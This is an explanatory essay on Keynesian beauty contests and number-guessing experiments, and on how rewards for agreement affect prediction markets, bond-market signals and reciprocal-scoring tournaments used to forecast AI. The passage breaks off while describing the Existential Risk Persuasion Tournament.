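# The Keynesian beauty contest and self-referential prediction in AI forecasting

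## What is a Keynesian beauty contest, and how do people play one?

A Keynesian beauty contest is a game that rewards each player for matching what the players as a group choose. The name comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investors to readers entering a newspaper competition to pick the prettiest faces. Economists have since applied the idea to share prices and central bank announcements. Researchers often use a laboratory version, in which players choose numbers instead of faces, to test how far people, and lately language models, reason about one another's choices.

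The game matters for forecasting because forecasters can be rewarded for matching either what happens or what other forecasters say. AI forecasting uses both methods. A forecast of whether a model will reach a given score by a given date is checked against the outcome, but some questions concern events so distant or hard to measure that organisers compare forecasters with each other instead. What a forecaster should report, and how much others can learn from it, depends on which method determines the reward.

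### Keynes's newspaper competition

In chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes asked how a stock exchange prices a business when nobody can estimate its earnings ten years ahead. He compared the process to a contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. A reader who wants to win sets personal taste aside and looks for the faces that other readers will pick, and those readers have the same problem.

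Keynes sorted the guessing into degrees. At the first degree, a reader picks the faces they find prettiest. At the second, the reader picks the faces that most people actually find prettiest. At the third, the reader is "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

Keynes used the comparison to describe professional investors. He thought that most of them used their skill to guess what the market would pay for a share in three months or a year, rather than to correct the mistakes of an ignorant public. In his example, it makes no sense to pay 25 for an investment that you think is worth 30 if you also expect the market to value it at 20 three months later. The game doesn't require anyone to be a fool, since professionals can play it among themselves. Keynes attributed their behaviour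 to the way the market is organised, with its constant opportunity to resell.

Keynes also considered the objection that a patient investor who ignored the game and bought on long-term prospects should beat the players in the end. He granted that such investors exist and that it makes a great difference to a market whether they predominate. But he thought the odds were against them, because long-term forecasting is harder and riskier than predicting the crowd, an investor who must sit out price swings cannot safely borrow much, and the committees that manage money consider an unconventional investor rash even when the investments succeed. Keynes based this argument on his observation of markets, without data, and he did not claim that predicting the crowd always works better than forecasting how a business will do.

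### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Experimenters mostly study the p-beauty contest, a number-guessing game related to Keynes's. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to p times the average of all the numbers wins a fixed prize, which is shared if players tie. Everyone knows p in advance, and it is often 2/3. Alain Ledoux invented the game and used it in the French puzzle magazine *Jeux & Stratégie* in the early 1980s, after thousands of readers had tied in a competition. *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* recounts that economists forgot about him until he turned up among some 6,000 chess players in an online version of the game.

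If p = 2/3 and the other players choose at random, their average will be about 50, and the best answer is two-thirds of that, 33.3. But if the others have worked this out too, they will choose 33.3, and the best answer falls to 22.2. Another round of this reasoning gives 14.8, and the next gives 9.9.

A stricter argument reaches the same result without assuming that anyone chooses at random. Even if every player picks 100, the target is only 66.7, so a number above 66.7 can never do better than 66.7, and a sensible player rules out everything higher. If all the players do this, the average cannot exceed 66.7 and the target cannot exceed 44.4. Ruling out everything above 44.4 lowers the highest possible target to 29.6, then to 19.8, and after ten rounds to 1.7. If the process continues indefinitely, only 0 remains. Everyone choosing 0 is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices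 from which no player gains by changing only their own. If everybody chose 3, for instance, each player would rather have chosen 2.

Each round of striking out numbers requires one more assumption. The first requires only that I am sensible, the second that I think the other players are sensible, the third that I think they believe this about everyone else, and so on without end. With many players, 0 is the right answer only for someone who accepts all of these assumptions.

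With two players, this chain of reasoning is unnecessary, because a player who picks 0 can tie but never lose. The target is two-thirds of the midpoint between the two numbers, so it is always closer to the lower one. If I choose 0 and you choose 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is 10 away from my number and 20 away from yours. In a larger group, 0 can lose. If 99 people choose numbers that average 30 and I choose 0, the target is 19.8, and anyone who picked a number between 0 and 39.6 beats me.

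### What players choose

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, the economist Rosemarie Nagel (1995) ran ten experimental sessions of the game with 15 to 18 people each, using three values of p. Players sat far apart in a classroom and played four rounds, each with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13). After each round, Nagel's team wrote all the chosen numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard.

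| p | Players | First-round average | Equilibrium | By the fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.05 | all choose 0 | more than half the choices below 1 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 36.73 | all choose 0 | session medians between 3 and 10 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.12 | all choose 0, or all choose 100 | 68% of players at 100 |

Nobody chose 0 in the first round when p was 1/2 or 2/3. Choices clustered around 50 multiplied by p once or twice, which for p = 2/3 means around 33 and 22, and almost half of the players in those sessions chose a number near one of the two. Only 6% to 10% of players were at the third step or beyond. Nagel chose p = 2/3 partly because it separates two theories of how players reason. Someone who starts from 100 and rules out impossible numbers would stop at 66.7 or 44.4, whereas someone who starts from a guess of 50 and responds to it would stop at 33.3 or 22.2. The data fit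 the second theory much better.

This pattern led to the idea of levels of reasoning, the number of rounds of "what will the others do, given what they expect?" that a player works through. A level-0 player picks arbitrarily. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is level 0 and picks 33.3, and a level-2 player assumes everyone else is level 1 and picks 22.2. A player who reasons through more levels does not necessarily win more money. In Nagel's first round with p = 2/3, the winning choice was about 25, close to a level-2 player's choice and far from the 0 that a perfect logician would pick.

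Players chose lower numbers over the four rounds, but Nagel found little sign that they were learning to think more deeply. When she measured each choice from the previous round's average, the most common depth stayed at two steps throughout, with those steps starting from a lower average each time. About 73% of the adjustments fit a simpler rule, in which players who had aimed too high relative to the last average aimed lower next time, and those who had aimed too low aimed higher.

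Newspaper contests later drew more players and gave them more time to think. In 1997 the economist Richard Thaler ran the two-thirds game in the *Financial Times*, with two business-class tickets across the Atlantic as the prize. Entrants could use only whole numbers, because the newspaper's lawyer feared that decimals would turn the contest into illegal gambling. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) reports an average of 18.91 and a winning number of 13, and compares this contest with one in a Spanish business daily and another in a German science magazine. The three contests drew 7,900 entries in all, and each showed peaks at 33, at 22 and at the equilibrium. Thaler repeated his contest in 2015, and in Chicago Booth's *Keynes’s ‘Beauty Contest’* he reports an average of 17.3 and a winning guess of 12, both close to the 1997 figures.

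Nagel and colleagues sampled 50 comments from German entrants who had found the equilibrium. Of these entrants, 21 chose 0 or 1, and 29 chose a higher number, usually below 10, because they doubted that everyone else would find it. Both groups guessed too low; the winning number was 14.7. Trying the game on other people first worked better. Twenty-one entrants said they had tested it on friends, relatives or school classes, and half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of entrants generally. One man ran a trial with 150 people on the internet, found that 14.81 would have won it, submitted 14.2 and narrowly missed the prize.

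Those comments also show why it is hard to infer a player's level from their number. A choice of 22 may come from someone who cannot think past the second step, or from someone who sees all the way to 0 but expects the others to stop at the first. The two-player game can separate these explanations, since 0 is safe there whatever the opponent chooses. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, tested it on first-year students in Barcelona who had no training in game theory. Of the 132 who played the two-player version first, 13 chose 0 in the opening round. After ten rounds, 25 of the 34 who saw their opponent's number each round chose 0, compared with 13 of the 52 who got no feedback.

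Doubt about other people cannot explain those opening choices, and Grosskopf and Nagel concluded that the players' own limited reasoning accounts for most of the behaviour. The stakes were small, roughly the price of a coffee per round, and the newspaper comments show that some people see the equilibrium and deliberately choose a higher number. Still, the Barcelona result is a good reason not to assume that a player who chooses a number above 0 has found the equilibrium and is allowing for others who haven't.

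### Keynes's own game has p = 1

Keynes's contest differs from the number game in one way that matters a great deal for forecasting, although Thaler calls the two formally identical. Keynes's readers try to match the average choice, while players of the number game aim for two-thirds of it. Nagel points out that matching the average corresponds to p = 1 in the number game's notation.

With p = 1 and more than two players, any number that everybody chooses is an equilibrium. If the others all say 83, I should say 83 too. A player who expects an average of 50 answers 50 at every level of reasoning, so Nagel ran no sessions with p = 1, because the choices could not have shown how far anyone had reasoned. The question with p = 1 is how people settle on the same equilibrium out of infinitely many, whereas with p below 1 there is only one, and the interesting question is how far people move towards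 it.

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed that people can converge without talking on a focal point, an answer that stands out to all of them. In a game where every shared answer has the same payoff, players have to use whatever cue they expect the others to notice. Schelling's evidence came from informal experiments. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, researchers have widely replicated it since 1994 and find that people easily identify focal points in games of this kind.

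A focal answer may have some connection with the truth. In 2011 the American radio programme *Planet Money* showed listeners three animal videos and asked one group which animal was the cutest, and another group which one most people would choose. A kitten won both times, with 50% of the first group and 76% of the second. The second group's answers reflected people's taste but exaggerated how widely it was shared. The rules didn't guarantee any connection with taste, because if everyone had expected everyone else to name the first video on the list, naming it would have worked just as well.

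### When both truth and agreement pay

Most forecasters want to be right, but they also have something to gain from staying near the consensus. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, built the standard model of this situation. Each person picks a number and loses points for its squared distance from the true value, with weight 1−r, and for its distance from everyone else's numbers, with weight r. The second part is zero-sum, so people near the crowd gain what the others lose. Each person's best choice is (1−r) times their estimate of the true value plus r times their estimate of the average choice.

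Everyone sees one public signal, such as a published figure, and each person also has a private signal that nobody else sees. Both equal the truth plus random error. The public signal has precision *a* and the private signal has precision *b*, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Someone who cared only about the truth would give the private signal a weight of b/(a+b).

To find the equilibrium, suppose that all the others put weight k on their private signals and 1−k on the public one. Private errors cancel out across a large crowd, so the average choice will be k times the truth plus 1−k times the public signal. My own best choice then puts a weight of (1−r+rk) × b/(a+b) on my private signal. In equilibrium I do what everyone else does, so this must equal k, and solving for k gives

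k = (1−r)b / (a + (1−r)b).

Morris and Shin prove that this is the only equilibrium for any r between 0 and 1. When the signals are equally precise (a = b), the weight is 1/2 at r = 0 and 1/6 at r = 0.8, and it shrinks to 0 as r approaches 1. The table sets both precisions to 1 and also shows the accuracy the formula implies.

| Weight on agreement, r | Weight on private information | Mean squared error of one forecast | Mean squared error of a large group's average |
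|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| approaching 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is the most worrying. Averaging many forecasts helps because private errors cancel, but the error in a shared public signal doesn't cancel. At r = 0.8, the group's average is hardly more accurate than one member's forecast, even though the members' combined private information is enough to determine the truth almost exactly. The members would also appear to agree closely, and a reader would be wrong to treat that agreement as independent confirmation.

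Keynes's degrees of guessing explain why the public signal gets so much weight. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) give the intuition in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, using two equally precise signals, one public and one private. I weight them equally when I estimate the truth, but I lean towards the public signal when I estimate the average opinion, because the others have seen it too and have not seen my private one. The weight on private information halves with each further degree, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, until only the public signal remains in the limit. A person who gains from agreement in effect averages over all these degrees, giving the higher ones more weight as r rises.

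The model excludes r = 1. At that value the payoff no longer depends on the truth, so the equilibrium is no longer unique. Any rule that everyone follows is then an equilibrium, as in Keynes's own game. The public signal is the natural focal point, but a round number would also work.

Morris and Shin concluded that when agreement counts for more than half, better public information can make people's choices worse, because they lean on it too heavily. This policy conclusion is still disputed. The economist Lars Svensson answered with a paper subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*. He has some support from their model, in which a small improvement in the public signal does harm only if that signal is less than one-eighth as precise as each person's private information. For most values of r, the threshold is even lower. But people put extra weight on public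 information whenever agreement earns them anything, however precise the public signal is.

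## When do traders in a prediction market bet on each other instead of the event?

A prediction market sells contracts that usually pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read the price as a probability. The standard reply to Keynes is that these contracts leave no room for a beauty contest, because each one settles at $0 or $1, usually soon, while nobody ever announces the true worth of a company's shares. Blockworks' *Can prediction markets make it rain?* explains that, in theory, traders therefore shouldn't need to care what other people think.

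The reply works for a trader who holds the contract until it resolves. Keynes's investor turned down a bargain only because he expected the market to undervalue it three months later. If an outside event made the investment pay its true value in cash on that date, he could buy it and ignore the market's valuation. In Morris and Shin's model, his weight on agreeing with others would be zero.

A prediction market becomes a beauty contest if traders plan to sell before the event, or if other people's votes decide who gets paid. Prices can also change what traders believe or change the event itself, and people can easily mistake these effects for a beauty contest.

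### Selling before the event

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if an AI system has reached some milestone by then. It costs 20 cents, and a trader thinks the chance is 60%. Holding the contract turns 20 cents into an expected 60 cents, a return of about 11.6% a year. If savings accounts pay 5%, this is a good bet for anyone who can afford to lose the 20 cents.

Now suppose the trader needs the money back after one year. Selling beats the savings account only if the price has risen above $0.21, and that depends on what other traders think by then. If the others are content with an expected return of 5% a year, today's price of 20 cents means that they put the chance at about 33%. It doesn't mean 20%, because money locked up for ten years has to earn interest. On the same assumption, the trader could sell for these prices after a year:

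| Chance that the other traders give after one year | Price | Return on $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.16 | −19% |
| 32.6% (no change) | $0.21 | 5% |
| 40% | $0.26 | 29% |
| 60% | $0.39 | 93% |

The trader's own estimate of 60% affects the sale only indirectly. If the estimate is right, signs that the milestone is coming should appear more often than the other traders expect, and some of those signs may persuade them within the year.

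Allen and colleagues modeled the price of an asset when every trader is in this position. The asset pays off on a known final date, but each generation of traders buys it at one date and sells it to the next generation at the following date. Each trader knows the past prices and has a private signal of the asset's value. The last generation bases its bids on its estimate of the payoff, the generation before it bases its bids on its estimate of the last generation's price, and so on back to the first. The first price is therefore an average expectation of an average expectation, and so on, with one expectation for each trading date.

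Each repetition moves weight from private to public information, just as each further degree of guessing does. If the two are equally precise and traders learn nothing from prices, private information has a weight of only about 0.1% with ten dates to go. It gets more weight when traders do learn from prices. Even so, Allen and colleagues prove that at every date except the last, the price tends to be further from the true value than the traders' average estimate is. The price also approaches the true value slowly, although every trader in the model is rational.

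The bias towards public information comes from traders' short horizons. Allen and colleagues also solved a two-period version in which the same traders stay to the end, and the bias disappeared in the limiting case they compared. They argue that it would return even if only some traders had to cash out early.

It is unclear how much this matters in real markets. Asterisk (2026) analysed contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, and found that among those lasting 90 days or more, the more heavily traded ones were more accurate. That is mildly reassuring, since trading should not improve the forecast if traders are only guessing about each other. But 90 days is much shorter than ten years, and the sample offers little evidence about AI, since Asterisk found only dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in total volume, on questions such as which laboratory will have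 the top model on a given date.

Traders can resell even short contracts before they expire. In *Guessing Games*, the economist Rajiv Sethi describes a Polymarket account that opened on 14 January 2026 and spent over $40,000 on contracts that would pay if the United States struck Iran that same day. The account paid an average of 15.6 cents per contract. The price reached 55 cents within hours, but no strike came and the contracts expired worthless.

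Sethi thinks it quite likely that the trader had learned of a real plan but not that it had been postponed. But Polymarket's transactions are public, and some traders look for suspected insiders to copy. Someone could pose as an insider, wait for copiers to push up the price, and bet against the strike from a second account. If the price reached 40 cents and the second bet won, they would gain 40 cents on each contract in that account and lose 15.6 cents on each one in the first. The strategy requires a correct guess about how other traders will react, but no information about Iran.

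### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

The bond market is the largest market that people have used to forecast AI. In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that low interest rates were evidence against transformative AI arriving soon, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. They developed the argument later that year in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

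The argument starts from a standard formula for the real (after-inflation) interest rate, r = ρ + σg. Here g is the expected growth rate, σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time, and ρ measures how much they discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have less reason to save. Either belief makes savings scarcer and raises the rate. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, the real rate rises from 3% to 31% if people go from being certain of 2% annual growth to being certain of 30%.

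Chow and colleagues then took a well-known forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, and put it into a version of the model that allows for uncertainty. The model produced a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no chance of such AI. A 50% chance by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points. The actual 30-year rate in the United States at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to come soon, or investors were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates.

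The main difficulty is when the bet would pay. An investor who expects AI to kill everyone in 2030 cannot collect in 2030, and one who expects enormous wealth for all will collect when extra money hardly matters. The bet is useful only if many other investors change their minds while there is still time to spend the winnings. An investor who expects them to stay unconvinced until the end has no reason to bet now, even if they know what is coming. Keynes's investor also depends on what other investors come to believe, but with AI, the day when a correct forecast would pay regardless of their beliefs may never come.

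Chow and colleagues acknowledged that the market might never have a chance to correct itself, but thought that this required a sudden takeover and a good deal of scepticism about financial markets. If AI speeds up growth for several years first, other investors will have time to notice. They also pointed out that someone who expects the world to end can borrow and spend now, even if nobody else agrees. But one person's spending does not move an economy's interest rate. I think the low rates of 2022 are good evidence that few savers expected transformative AI soon, but much weaker evidence of what the best-informed investors expected.

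A later paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026), examined how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which the median forecast date for general AI on the website Metaculus moved earlier.

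The simple theory predicts the opposite for good news about AI. In a standard model, this result would mean that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether investors became more pessimistic about growth. One alternative explanation, which Andrews and Farboodi credit to Kung and colleagues, is that good AI news improves the government's expected finances and makes its debt safer. Another is that the gains go to wealthy households, who save more of them.

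According to Andrews and Farboodi, a follow-up paper, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bond prices seem to respond to AI, but economists cannot yet translate the response into a forecast. They also cannot tell from a six-week change in yields whether investors revised their own view of AI or expected others to buy bonds.

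### When voters decide who gets paid

A trader who holds a contract to the end still depends on someone to decide what happened. At Kalshi, a staff member applies the written rules. Polymarket relies on a vote among people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, owners lock up some of their tokens to gain the right to vote, and the winning answer determines which Polymarket traders get paid. The system then takes tokens from the voters on the losing side and gives them to the voters on the winning side.

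The voters are playing Keynes's original game, with p = 1. A voter who is certain the answer is "no" but expects most others to vote "yes" earns more by voting "yes". If everyone expects everyone else to give a false answer, nobody gains by telling the truth alone.

Astral Codex Ten argues that the truth is still the most natural focal point. All the voters have access to the facts, but they would need some way to settle on the same false answer. If an attacker buys tokens and votes for a false answer, honest voters can outvote them and take those tokens. The tokens also lose value if people stop trusting the votes, so every owner has some interest in correct answers.

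The last two protections have limits. Voting against an attacker is profitable only for people who expect enough others to do the same. Someone who owns few tokens loses little when a false result lowers the tokens' value, but bears the whole penalty for voting with the minority.

These protections failed in early 2025 in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. In February, voters decided that an apparent agreement did not count, and the agreement then collapsed. In March, when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, traders who held "yes" contracts argued again that the February agreement had counted, and the vote moved towards "yes".

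Polymarket can recommend an answer, and voters almost always follow it because they expect other voters to. This time, an employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, too late for voters to switch. Polymarket's representatives saw which way the vote was going and changed their recommendation to "yes". The final vote was 99% "yes", but that is almost no evidence about Ukraine, because by the end even voters who thought "yes" was wrong had a reason to choose it.

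Astral Codex Ten considers this the only real failure among the disputes it reviewed, and Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month. More often, disputes arise because the truth itself is unclear. Traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, and he then appeared in jackets that might or might not have been suits. The voters who decided the outcome were supposed to follow both their own earlier rulings and the media's wording. When the two conflicted, the voters switched sides several times before settling on "no". A contract on whether an AI system counts as "general" by a certain date could easily have the same problem.

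Traders who foresee a disputed vote have to price it in. Someone who is sure that no deal exists but sees a 70% chance of a "yes" vote should value the contract at 70 cents. Nechepurenko (2026) points out in *Price as Focal Point* that a casual reader cannot tell how much of a price reflects the event and how much reflects the expected vote.

A market can also settle wrongly without being a beauty contest. Polymarket once used a research institute's map to settle a question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Someone at the institute had altered the map without approval, so Polymarket paid the wrong traders. Traders had to predict what the map would show, which didn't match what had happened in the town, but they didn't have to guess what other traders thought.

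### When prices change beliefs or events

The trader in the earlier example thinks an AI milestone has a 60% chance and sees a contract at 20 cents. In a beauty contest, the trader still believes 60% but doesn't buy, because he or she expects other people's opinions to keep the resale price low. In herding, the trader takes the low price as evidence that others know something and lowers the estimate to, say, 35%. In a self-fulfilling forecast, investors see the low price and stop funding the work, so the milestone becomes less likely. The price stays low in all three cases, but holding the contract until it resolves helps only in the first, where the problem is the resale price.

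Herding can be sensible. In an online discussion, *A semi-technical question about prediction markets and private info*, one participant imagines a price that probably reflects someone else's single roll of a die. A trader who has also rolled the die should combine the two results. The risk is a cascade, in which traders defer to the price entirely and it never reflects their own information. The discussion suggests that traders avoid this by betting whenever they have information the price doesn't reflect, to move the price in the direction of that information.

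Mantovani and Filippin, in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?*, tested how people handle this in a laboratory. They divided 440 participants in Milan into 40 markets of 11 traders. In each of 12 rounds, a computer randomly picked one of four urns, which held 47, 49, 51 and 53 blue marbles out of 100. A contract paid 100 units if most of the marbles in the chosen urn were blue. Each trader in a market privately received a different number within five of the true count. Traders who saw 45 or less could be certain that blue was not the majority, and those who saw 55 or more that it was.

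Half the markets used open trading, in which everyone could see the bids and completed trades. The other half collected sealed orders and announced a single price at the end. Traders stated their beliefs before and after each round, and the experimenters paid them for accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

Before trading, people whose number ruled out a blue majority put its probability at about 4%. Afterwards they put it at 13% in the open markets and 16% in the sealed ones. People whose number guaranteed a blue majority went from about 97% to 90% in the open markets and 84% in the sealed ones. In both formats, the average trader knew less after trading than before. Beliefs had moved towards the price, even among people whose own number proved the answer.

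The prices did better. In the open markets, closing prices were not significantly different from the average of what the traders' private numbers implied, while sealed-order prices stayed closer to 50. Mantovani and Filippin suggest that traders at first bid as if they knew less than they did, and that open trading made their bids reflect more of what they knew. Someone who saw only the price could therefore learn from it even as the traders themselves became less accurate. But even open-market prices mostly ended well short of 0 or 100, although the 11 numbers together were enough to identify the urn.

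Nechepurenko argues that a market price can change the event it predicts. Many people may privately doubt that a candidate can win, but donors and officials hesitate to act until they know that others share those doubts. Everyone can see a public price and knows that others have seen it. If the price becomes a focal point, donors may withhold money and journalists may describe the campaign as finished, which makes defeat more likely. Nechepurenko expects the effect to be strongest when a price change lasts, people trust the market, and no other signal, such as a poll, contradicts the price.

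After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the Polymarket price for Biden's withdrawal rose from about 19% to about 50% by the next day, and party figures were watching. The debate also raised Trump's price by 11 percentage points, but 9 of those points disappeared within four hours. A similar jump after the assassination attempt on Trump in July did not fade. Nechepurenko combines how long a price change lasts with measures of the trading behind it to create an index of how much influence the change should have. The July jump scores 0.68 and the debate jump scores 0.15. These scores rest partly on rough estimates of the trading data, and they predict influence without measuring it.

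A confident forecast can also make the outcome it predicts less likely. On the day of the 2016 referendum, betting markets gave Britain about a 75% chance of staying in the European Union, and it voted to leave. The price may have made Remain supporters complacent and alarmed Leave supporters, or it may just have been wrong. Nechepurenko acknowledges that the size of these effects is unknown, because donors, journalists and voters respond to polls and news at the same time as prices.

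## Can forecasters of AI be scored by how well they predict one another?

A forecaster who correctly predicts human extinction by 2100 can never be paid for it, and one who correctly rules it out has to wait until 2100. Other questions can never be settled, such as how many lives a policy would have saved if a government had adopted it. To get careful answers to such questions, some organisers deliberately create a beauty contest by paying forecasters now for predicting what other forecasters say.

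### Paying people to agree

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong forecasting records and splitting them into separate groups. Each person earns more the closer their forecast comes to the other group's median. Anyone who expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same.

Forecasters who are scored on how well they predict one another may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each wins a prize if all three give the same answer, and otherwise nobody does. Agreement on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium. If Bob and Charlie say 0, Anna loses the prize by doing the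 modelling and answering 500 million.

Karger and colleagues add assumptions to single out 500 million. Anna always works hard, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group does. Everyone also believes that people who do the work will reach the same number. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too. Technically, it is also an equilibrium for both of them to say 0 and win nothing, because neither can win by switching alone. But they have no reason to aim for that outcome.

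This argument relies on a rule that lets one person spoil the prize for everybody. For real tournaments, Karger and colleagues recommend paying people by their squared distance from the other group's median. One honest person barely affects a median: if 49 people say 0, the median is 0 whatever Anna says. The method therefore works only if forecasters believe that most of the other group will make an effort, which is why it calls for superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in *Mantic Monday 11/1/21* (2021) that the challenge in an open tournament would be to guess what the worst forecasters will say.

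Karger and colleagues also offer a more general model, in which forecasters care about both the truth and the prize. Each forecaster gathers private information, which becomes more precise with effort. The best policy is to report what that information suggests, and a bigger prize makes forecasters work harder. This is more encouraging than Morris and Shin's result, in which people who gain from agreement neglect their private information. The results differ because Karger and colleagues' forecasters have no public information to use. People who forecast AI have plenty, including benchmark trends, surveys and each other's published estimates, so Morris and Shin's model seems closer to their situation.

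### Testing the method on questions with answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried reciprocal scoring on questions they could check within a month. They asked 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, each with five $100 prizes.

One group competed on Brier scores, which measure the squared distance between forecast and outcome and reward people for reporting what they believe. The reciprocal group competed to come closest to a superforecaster panel's forecasts. A lottery decided who won in the control group. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, with zero set at the control group's average. Lower numbers mean better forecasts.

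| Group | People | Error of central forecasts | Error of full distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The reciprocal and Brier groups were almost equally accurate on central forecasts (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. Participants also expressed their uncertainty by assigning probabilities to a range of values. When Karger and colleagues scored these full distributions, the Brier group did better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). The reciprocal group put in about as much effort, spending a median of 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for the Brier group and 37 for the control group.

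This is good evidence that people forecast well when their reward depends on matching good forecasters. But Karger and colleagues paid the superforecasters on the panel for accuracy, so the experiment was not a closed beauty contest. The panel had no reason to care what anyone else said, so a participant who picked a conspicuous round number would have scored badly. The experiment didn't test what happens when the people being predicted are also trying to predict others.

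A second study did score forecasters by how well they predicted one another. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how 13 policies would change that number. Karger and colleagues paid them more the closer their estimates were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, although they had no contact with each other.

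The forecasters were paid for agreeing, so their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. The only forecasts that could be checked against real outcomes were poor. Their median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were nearly 379,000 in 2020 and nearly 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander points out that a forecaster could match the scientific evidence on such policies just by finding the best published paper and reporting its results. Two teams could also agree with each other by reporting the same paper.

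After the tournament, 12 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### What happens to private insight?

Alexander's main objection is that the method penalises anyone who is better informed than the rest. If you overhear Vladimir Putin planning to start a nuclear war tomorrow, you can profit by betting on it in a prediction market, but a beauty contest rewards you for keeping quiet because the other forecasters don't know.

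Karger and colleagues reply that when teams are large, a forecaster rarely has information that nobody on the other team has. Suppose a forecaster has read an important article in an obscure language, and each of the 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should use the article.

The reply depends heavily on that 10%. If each person's chance is 1%, the whole team misses the article about 60% of the time. Whoever finds it must also persuade about half of their colleagues, because the discovery has to move the team's median. This is why Karger and colleagues want information to flow freely within each team. The 50 chances are also unlikely to be independent, because people with similar training who read the same sources tend to miss the same things.

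Suppose the article raises the forecaster's own estimate of some risk from 10% to 30%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the other team will find it and also move to 30%, and that otherwise they will stay at 10%. Her best report under squared-distance scoring is then 18%. If the argument were one that nobody else was likely to find, her best report would be close to 10%, even though her own estimate was 30%. An employee of an AI company who has seen an unreleased model's results would be in this position.

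Other forms of peer prediction, which score answers against other people's answers, are designed to reward such insights. In Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, people give their own answer and also predict how common each answer will be. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of people answer "yes" and the average prediction was 20%, "yes" earns the bonus even though most people said "no". The method works because people who hold an opinion tend to give higher estimates of how common it is than people who don't. The proof that honesty is the best strategy requires strong assumptions, such as that everyone held the same beliefs before getting any private information. Researchers have also applied peer prediction to language models.

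Self-resolving markets score forecasts against a better-informed target. Forecasters report one at a time, each seeing all the earlier reports, until the market stops at a random point. Most are then paid according to how well they predicted the last report. Because the last forecaster has seen all the others' reports, an unusual early forecast can still influence the target if later forecasters take it seriously.

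Alexander discusses a simpler idea from one of his readers, a chain of five-year markets. Traders in 2095 would bet on what happens in 2100, traders in 2090 would bet on the 2095 market's price, and so on back to the present. Nobody would have to wait more than five years to be paid. But this is nearly the same chain of short-lived traders that Allen and colleagues modelled, so each link should make prices depend less on private information and more on public information.

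### Forecasting extinction from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts worked on questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, each participant gave their own forecast for the years after 2030 and also predicted what the superforecasters and experts would forecast. The reciprocal score depended on their predictions of the others' forecasts.

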